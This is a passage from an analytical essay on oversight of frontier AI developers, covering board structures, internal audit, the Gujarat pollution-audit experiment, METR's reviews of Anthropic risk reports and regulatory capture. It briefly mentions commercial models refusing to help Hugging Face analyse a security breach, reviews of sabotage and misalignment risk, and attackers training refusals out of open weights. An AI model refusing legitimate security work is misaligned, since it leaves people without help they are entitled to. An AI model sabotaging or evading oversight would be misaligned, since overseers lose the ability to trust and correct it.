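The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their stakes doesn't remove their financial interest. Each owns about 240 million shares and would keep about 48 million after fulfilling the pledge, so each $1 rise in the share price would still add about $48 million to that founder's wealth. The founders may care far more about safety than about money, but outsiders can't check that.

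Investors without votes can also sell their shares. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It therefore needs either very large revenues or more money from investors, regardless of who elects its board.

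### OpenAI's advisers and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fails most of the six tests. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject its advice, and can make decisions without waiting for it. OpenAI included this last rule so that the group couldn't block a decision by delaying. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's power to override the group. The group could then act as a check on leadership, but leadership would still appoint its members.

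The staff who supply the advisory group's evidence have moved closer, within the company, to the people they are meant to check. OpenAI's first framework gave a dedicated Preparedness team the technical work of assessing catastrophic risks, and the team reported its findings to the advisory group. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

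The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides disagree less than it seems. Both say that senior staff in existing teams are taking charge of separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may well run better tests when they work beside the researchers who build the models, but they may also find it harder to tell those colleagues that a launch has to wait.

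OpenAI's board committee has much stronger powers, which state officials helped to secure. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met several conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

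That last power goes further than any power Anthropic's trust has. It also partly addresses the problem of a developer setting its thresholds too high, because the committee doesn't have to accept them. And since OpenAI made these promises to law enforcement officials, it can't drop them as easily as it could drop a paragraph from its framework.

The committee is less independent than its powers suggest. Its chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined only the Foundation's board and attends the company's board as an observer. When the new structure began, the Foundation's seven other directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, all sat on both boards. The Foundation also owned about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It wants to spend that wealth on charity, but a long delay to an important model would still make it poorer, and a rule telling directors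 to ignore profits can't ensure that they do.

The committee doesn't routinely approve the rules either. In its 2026 legal framework, OpenAI commits to present material changes to the committee "for oversight", while its legal department runs the process. The committee also had an oversight role in the Astra release. Oversight can be demanding, and the committee may have insisted on changes in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

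### The board that fired its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls the episode to ask who could refuse Anthropic's management today.

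The old board would have done well on several of the six tests. It controlled the company through a nonprofit, and its independent directors held no shares. It had the legal right to remove Altman but too little support to carry out the decision, because it couldn't run OpenAI without the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Some surely also trusted Altman more than the board, which explained itself poorly.

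The 2023 crisis over Sam Altman's firing at OpenAI is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people often assume. An independent review for OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and found that worries about product safety hadn't caused it. If the board had instead delayed one model by a month and published its reason, it might have kept the staff on its side. The narrower lesson is that replacing a company's leaders is a poor way to correct a particular judgment about risk. Anthropic's trust usually has this problem, because its main power is to change the directors. The revolt by OpenAI's staff also suggests that Anthropic's employees wouldn't necessarily vote for caution, since they own shares in their company too.

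### Checks that management bypassed or hurried

OpenAI's directors had earlier discovered that information didn't always reach them. Keach Hagey describes two incidents from 2022 in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Wall Street Journal, 2025). One involved the joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had to approve releases. Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

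At around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test. The test itself seems to have caused no harm, but a board can't object to a release it doesn't know about, and these directors depended on one employee's willingness to tell them.

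Managers can also weaken a check by giving it too little time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. According to one employee, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. GPT-4o didn't turn out to be catastrophically dangerous, but if the tests had found a serious problem in the final days, the testers would have had to cancel a launch that everyone around them was expecting.

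Cases like these probably make internal checks look worse than they are. A journalist may have nothing to report when a safety officer persuades a chief executive to wait two weeks, whereas someone may resign and talk if management ignores the officer. Developers could correct this impression, without revealing technical secrets, by publishing how often their internal bodies objected and what happened next.

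### What happened at banks with strong risk officers

Banks have had chief risk officers for longer than AI developers have had safety officers, so researchers can compare how the banks fared. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. They asked, for example, whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

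Banks that scored higher on risk management before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses, and better profits and share returns during it. The link between strong risk management and lower extreme risk also held from 1995 to 2010. A study of the same crisis by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better when the risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. This suggests that giving someone the title of risk officer isn't enough, and that it matters who the officer reports to.

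Cautious banks may simply have been more willing to appoint powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they could not rule it out because risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. The results still give some support to the view that internal checks can have a real effect.

Lessons from banking may not carry over fully to AI. A bank that lends recklessly loses its own money first, so its shareholders have reason to want a strong risk officer. An AI developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so its safety officer would mostly be protecting other people, and shareholders would get less in return for the officer's salary. Banks also have government supervisors who can examine the risk department and demand changes.

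Even a bank's internal limits hold only while management wants them to. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner of the Lehman Brothers collapse, found that the bank's managers had exceeded its own risk limits and raised them as its investments grew. He didn't think the company could successfully sue them for this, because the law gives managers wide freedom in business decisions.

### Three lines of defence and internal audit

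In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI developers divide responsibility for risk the way many banks and other large companies do. The first line is the teams that build and sell models, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is risk managers and compliance staff, who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal auditors, who work for the company but report to the board. They check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

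OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both resemble the second line. Schuett thinks developers lack internal auditors. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argues that auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than management does, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Unlike outsiders who see only the published results, an auditor could find out, for instance, how many analyses of a test a team had tried before reporting one, or whether anybody had followed up a complaint.

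Anthropic regularly reviews how it carries out its safety policy, and about once a year it pays a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures. The third party doesn't check whether the company's conclusions were right. For example, it might confirm that the chief executive signed the risk report without assessing the report's quality.

Several lines of defence work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each line catches 70 percent of wrongly reassuring conclusions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only

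0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent.

Now suppose that in one launch out of ten the commercial pressure is so strong that all three give way together. The share they miss rises to

10% + 90% × 2.7% = 12.4 percent.

Adding a fourth line of the same quality would only reduce this to 10.7 percent. The company would gain much more by protecting one of the existing lines from the pressure.

The board is the obvious place where all three could fail at once, because the auditors report to it. Schuett's proposal works well for a board that wants the truth and isn't getting it, as OpenAI's directors weren't in 2022. It helps less when the board understands the risk but wants the revenue anyway. That board can hear the auditors' findings and still approve the launch, and it also controls their budget.

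Auditors would still make that choice more uncomfortable by leaving a written record. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who make no serious effort to monitor a company's most important risks, or who ignore clear warnings. In 2021 a court allowed such a case against Boeing's directors, who allegedly had no proper system for hearing about aircraft safety before two 737 Max planes crashed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing because these lawsuits compensate the company rather than the people it harmed. Fear of a lawsuit may also lead a company's lawyers to discourage staff from writing down their doubts.

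A developer could reduce the problem by sending the auditors' findings to people with less to gain, such as Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board. Schuett regards internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute goes further and wants OpenAI to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. The board could still approve the release, but the authorities would know that the model had crossed the threshold.

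## Outside reviewers whom the developer chooses and pays

A developer can hire an outside reviewer instead of assessing itself, but the reviewer then has a conflict of interest too. A paid reviewer that writes a harsh report could lose its next contract, and because only a handful of companies build frontier models, losing one client means losing much of the market. Even an unpaid reviewer depends on the developer for future access, since nobody can examine an unreleased model or an internal risk assessment without the developer's permission.

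Other industries have relied on such reviewers for decades. In one of them, researchers managed to change the arrangement and measure what happened.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors, factories and regulators still all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

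*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator on 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half of the factories under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000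 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new rules, such false reports were 80 percent less likely, at about 6 percent of audits. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported them accurately.

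Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the factories that hadn't hired them. So the new rules changed how the same firms reported, and didn't just attract more honest people. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment favoured their clients however they were paid, but they still worked for one side, whereas under the new rules the Gujarat auditors no longer worked for the factory.

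The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each would be weak alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with the re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor.

AI models are harder to review than factory pollution, which has a legal limit and can be measured again with the same equipment to expose a false reading. No instrument can measure whether a model gives "significant" help with a weapon. The Gujarat regulator could also fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. Better incentives could therefore make AI reviewers more honest, but their findings might still be wrong or ignored. Parts of the Gujarat design would still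 transfer easily. For example, a second team paid from a common fund could repeat a random fifth of a developer's hacking tests.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Companies that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agency that rates the bonds. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the big agencies gave their highest rating to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated that highly in 2006 were later downgraded.

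Much of this was bad forecasting, since many people who had nothing to gain from the ratings also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the agencies' commercial interests also played a part. In one, the team that monitored existing ratings at a single agency was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The other compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

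In 2008 New York's attorney general made the credit rating agencies agree to charge for their ratings upfront, so that issuers couldn't pay only for a favourable one, but issuers still chose the agency. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. AI reviewers resemble rating agencies more than pollution auditors, because they too give opinions about rare disasters to a small number of large clients.

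### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Of the policies described so far, Anthropic's has the most detailed rules on outside review. The company must obtain a full review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the public version omits that much, so management can't prevent a review by denying it. The trust can also request a review in other cases, but unless it does, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on biological weapons without one.

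Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, which brings the review requirement much closer to applying. But the requirement concerns particular models, while the declaration was based on the company's overall pace of progress, so Anthropic still has to decide which models the requirement covers.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting the board and getting the trust's approval. The reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid. The policy's example of whom to avoid is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90 percent of its income from AI developers might still qualify. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't be relatives,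 partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed. They can publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except confidential information, and the company asks them to assess whether its redactions were reasonable. The policy entitles them to the report and some time for questions, but not to repeat the tests behind it. They receive the report after the chief executive has approved it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to hold their review before the board's review, and may later require this.

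| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Anthropic's required reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The factory | Chance | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The policy doesn't specify |
| Who re-checks the work | In practice, hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | Nobody |
| Who can act on a bad result | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic |

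### The reviews published so far

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

The next review was more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company hadn't adequately supported this claim. It published an original and an updated version of the review in May, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. A reviewer with no power over a release may still get the developer to improve its argument.

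Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto publication, although its policy promises future reviewers more freedom than that. It didn't veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

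The other review drew on METR's 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold. Whether the review influenced that decision isn't public.

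*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with a private version that METR had seen. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false. But the statement hid how close to 2 the company thought the speedup was, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

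METR's terms vary between engagements. For its early look at Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid and had 10 business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR confidential information for a broader report that it could publish without their approval. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

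*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also warns about exit clauses, which let a developer keep unfavourable findings private and disclose only that a review took place. Suppose reviewers complete 100 honest reviews and 30 are unfavourable. If developers withhold the findings of 20 of those, the public sees findings from 80 reviews, and only 10 of them (12.5 percent) are unfavourable. All 80 are accurate, but together they make the industry look safer than it is. Disclosing that the other 20 reviews took place helps a little, because readers can ask why their findings are missing.

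### Who the evaluators are

Critics accuse outside evaluators of being too close to two different groups. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have faced criticism for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe. Evaluators who belong to it might be quick to see danger. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer connected to the campaign group ControlAI, argues instead that evaluation organisations aren't independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. If everyone waits for an evaluator to find a danger, the developer no longer has to show that its model is safe.

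Both sides can cite evidence about funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. The developers had done 68 percent of them themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some were funded by developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Most of the remaining money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

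Reviewers who refuse developers' money can still have conflicts of interest. Two major donors to AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. The minimum conditions in Anthropic's policy cover the finances of a reviewer and its staff but not those of its donors. They also exclude relatives but not friends or former colleagues, although the field is small and people often change employers.

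In its published reviews, METR rejected Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 but agreed that the risk from the July models was low, which suggests that it is neither trying to please Anthropic nor determined to find danger. These reviews are a small sample, though, and even an evaluator without these biases may share its clients' assumptions. More evaluators with different backgrounds and funding would help, because some might notice mistakes that others miss.

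### Whether developers act on the findings

A good review does little for safety if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how companies responded to outside evaluations. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings in these reports and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that an identifiable model or developer might pose a hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

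For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86 percent overstates how often companies did nothing. The study counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not responding, though it can have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of a fix may help attackers get around it. The figure is better evidence about accountability, because in about six cases out of seven, an outsider who read about a serious problem couldn't find out from the company what it had done in response. Developers could improve this with little effort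 by replying publicly to each finding, even if only to disagree.

### A design for AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more systematic approach. An auditor would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. The audit would cover individual models and the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety. Four levels of assurance would show how much the auditor had to take on trust.

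| Level | What it offers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a fuller view of company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
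| 4 | Able to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The audit levels would stop a company from presenting a ten-day look at a model as a full investigation. They also show how limited today's reviews are, because even an auditor at the second level couldn't rule out that the company had deceived it in some important way. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held, since a conclusion about a model may be out of date within weeks.

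To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They also suggest a body to oversee the auditors. They want alternatives to payment by the audited company "urgently explored", but don't make auditing conditional on them.

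The Gujarat evidence suggests that payment and selection deserve more weight than this. The old system there already had certification, limits on repeat work and a threat of expulsion, yet nearly a third of its audits were false. The regulator barely looked at the reports, so stricter enforcement might have made those safeguards work. But the system improved greatly once factories could no longer choose and pay their auditors. A levy on developers, with a government or independent body assigning the auditors, would come closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. Several people who wrote the paper belong to organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but people from outside the auditing business should also help design the market.

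### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review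 compliance.

These commitments extend outside auditing to companies that have said little about their own checks, such as Meta and xAI. But each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the commitments set no date for the auditors to finish. The deadlines also let a company hire its auditor a month before it has its own standards, which the auditor might apply. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. A binding accord would stop companies from dropping the audits but wouldn't by itself change who chooses the auditor.

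### Auditing rules that the company wrote

Even a perfectly independent auditor can certify compliance with a bad rule. If a developer promises very little, an auditor will find that it kept its promise, and the public may mistake this for a finding that the model is safe. Auditing might even encourage developers to make vaguer promises. An auditor could have caught xAI breaking its 50 percent limit on dishonesty in 2025, but would have much less to catch under the 2026 framework, which has no such limit.

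Supporters of auditing can reply that auditors needn't confine themselves to the company's rules. In the design by Brundage and colleagues, auditors also apply regulations and the industry's best practices, and choose their own measures instead of validating the company's. Anthropic's outside reviewers may criticise its reasoning and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Even an auditor limited to the company's rules can report that a rule is too vague to check, which would embarrass the company.

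This answers the objection for substantive reviews, such as METR's, but not for procedural checks, such as the compliance review that Anthropic commissions about once a year. It also makes the choice of reviewer more important. An auditor that only checks whether procedures were followed has little reason to offend its client, whereas one that calls the client's rules inadequate may not be invited back.

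### Is there anything to verify yet?

An auditor needs a precise claim to check and an accepted way to check it. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks both are still missing for the risk of losing control of AI. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about this risk are too general to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Alignment benchmarks aren't an adequate check, because developers may have trained their models to do well on them.

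Cotra would rather have outsiders work like scientists, investigating important questions about risk and publishing as much of their evidence as possible so that readers could reach their own conclusions. Companies could then copy safety methods that work for their rivals, and independent scientists could help write standards. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, because nobody can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one if the reviewer publishes only a verdict.

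This argument is persuasive for a claim like "the risk of losing control is very low", but developers also make claims that are much easier to check. An auditor with access to company records could confirm which training runs OpenAI stopped during the Astra episode, or how many people Anthropic moved to safety work in November. Checks like these need no new science, so outsiders could do them while researchers are still working out how dangerous the models are.

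Reviewers also need the developer's consent to publish evidence, and companies have commercial and security reasons to refuse. Brundage and colleagues think many details should stay confidential, so they want trusted experts to inspect them on the public's behalf. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up, METR had to withhold most of its best evidence, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still had to trust METR's judgment, but the table showed them how much of the case depended on that trust.

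## Self-set thresholds as an advantage over rivals and open-weight developers

Some competitors worry that a large developer will write strict rules it can afford to follow, then persuade governments to impose them on companies that can't. A company could do this and still judge its own models too leniently, which is the concern discussed so far.

### The accusation against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this charge. On 14 October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

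Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, and the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei argued that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. This holds for startups that build products on Claude, but those that train their own models compete with Anthropic.

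Anthropic can point to the details of the laws it supported to answer the charge that it seeks an advantage over rivals. When it endorsed California's SB 53, it praised the bill for exempting startups and smaller companies. But it also noted that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, so complying would cost them little.

The security engineer Niels Provos makes the charge more carefully than Sacks did. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, points out that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and long reports on its models. If the law makes these a condition of releasing a model, an expense Anthropic chose becomes a barrier for its rivals. Provos accepts that Anthropic may be sincere but argues that the rule would protect its profits anyway.

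### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out newcomers. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which hadn't let a new major carrier start since 1938. Companies tend to get their way because each has a lot to gain and will pay for lobbying, while each customer loses too little to bother organising. Stigler's theory allows for weak rules as well as strict ones, since an industry with enough influence might equally obtain rules that leave it alone.

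Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might want a rule that raises its own costs. A company that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money at first and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs instead may benefit the company at once, because the competitor has to charge more or sell less. The strategy is profitable when the company gains more from higher prices and new customers than the rule costs it.

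If complying with a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.25 percent of it on compliance, and one with $500 million spends 10 percent. If the smaller company leaves the market, some of its customers will move to the larger one. The larger company would recover its $50 million by gaining $125 million in sales, a quarter of what the smaller company sold, if it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit.

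If the larger company was already spending $45 million a year on the same work voluntarily, the law costs it only $5 million more, so it comes out ahead after winning $12.5 million in sales, or 2.5 percent of the smaller company's business. A developer that adopts a demanding safety framework early therefore has more to gain from turning it into law, even if its only motive for adopting it was safety.

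### Safeguards that depend on keeping the model

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on most of the safeguards in the leading companies' frameworks, however much it spends, because they work only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

| Safeguard | If the developer keeps the model | If the developer publishes the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | Cover every conversation the developer hosts | Users can run the model without them |
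| Banning dangerous users | Cuts off their access | They keep their copies |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Keeps the model out of criminals' hands | Has no purpose, since anyone can download them |
| Training the model to refuse | Attackers have to find a jailbreak | Attackers can also train the refusals away |
| Fixing a flaw after release | Protects everyone at once | Old copies stay in use |
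| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Can work | Can work, though users may put some of it back |

Leaving material out of training is the most promising of these for open-weight developers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts relevant to biological weapons before training fairly small models. The models withstood extensive attempts to train the missing knowledge back in, but could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation. How this would work for hacking is also less clear, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write good software.

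Anthropic's recommendations to the industry assume that a developer keeps its model weights private. For its lower biological and chemical weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through its products "or via theft of model weights". This wording doesn't cover people who download published weights, which is the main way an open-weight model could cause harm. If the recommendation were applied to them too, as its purpose suggests, the developer of a capable open-weight model would find it very hard to meet.

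The company's proposal for legislation has a similar gap. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) lists detailed duties for developers but doesn't mention open weights, either to forbid them or to explain how their developers could comply. In extreme cases, a government agency could require a company to restrict access to a model already in use. A company can't do that once it has published the model's weights. As Provos notes, the government would have to restrict hosting, distribution or commercial use, and foreign copies would remain available to anyone willing to ignore American law.

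Precaution also restricts open-weight developers more. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, it added safeguards and sold the model. An open-weight developer with the same doubt would have to withhold the weights or publish them despite the risk. If developers had this doubt about ten models and nine were harmless, cautious companies that keep their weights private would add unnecessary safeguards to nine models, while cautious companies that publish weights would withhold nine harmless models.

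The thresholds may still be fair. A developer can't recall a model or see who is misusing it once the weights are published, so it should have better evidence of safety before publishing them. A neutral regulator might also decide that some models are too dangerous to publish. But a threshold set far below the point of real danger would hurt open-weight developers much more than companies that sell access to closed models, and those companies have little reason to notice that it is too low.

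### Mistral's objection

The July 2026 AI Safety Index found that leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause, and it gave the French developer Mistral a failing grade. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised open-source work and argued that businesses using its models can build the safety controls they need. It also warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

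Mistral's first argument works for accidents, since a bank that uses an open model has good reason to control the model's behavior, but not for deliberate misuse, because a criminal won't install a filter. Open weights also can't fully explain the grade. Mistral could have answered the institute's survey and published the full safety framework it promised at Seoul while still releasing open weights, but it had done neither. xAI also received a failing grade, though it sells access to its leading models.

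The warning about closed doors is harder to dismiss. Outsiders can't easily repeat OpenAI's measurements of Astra's full hacking ability, but any well-equipped laboratory could repeat such tests on a model with published weights. Open models can also be useful in an emergency. Provos reports that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 events from its July breach. An open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2, finished the analysis in hours on the company's own machines.

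### A leaked bill that safety advocates found too weak

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Anthropic could have used the draft to ask for strict rules if it wanted to burden its rivals, but most critics of the draft said its rules were too lax.

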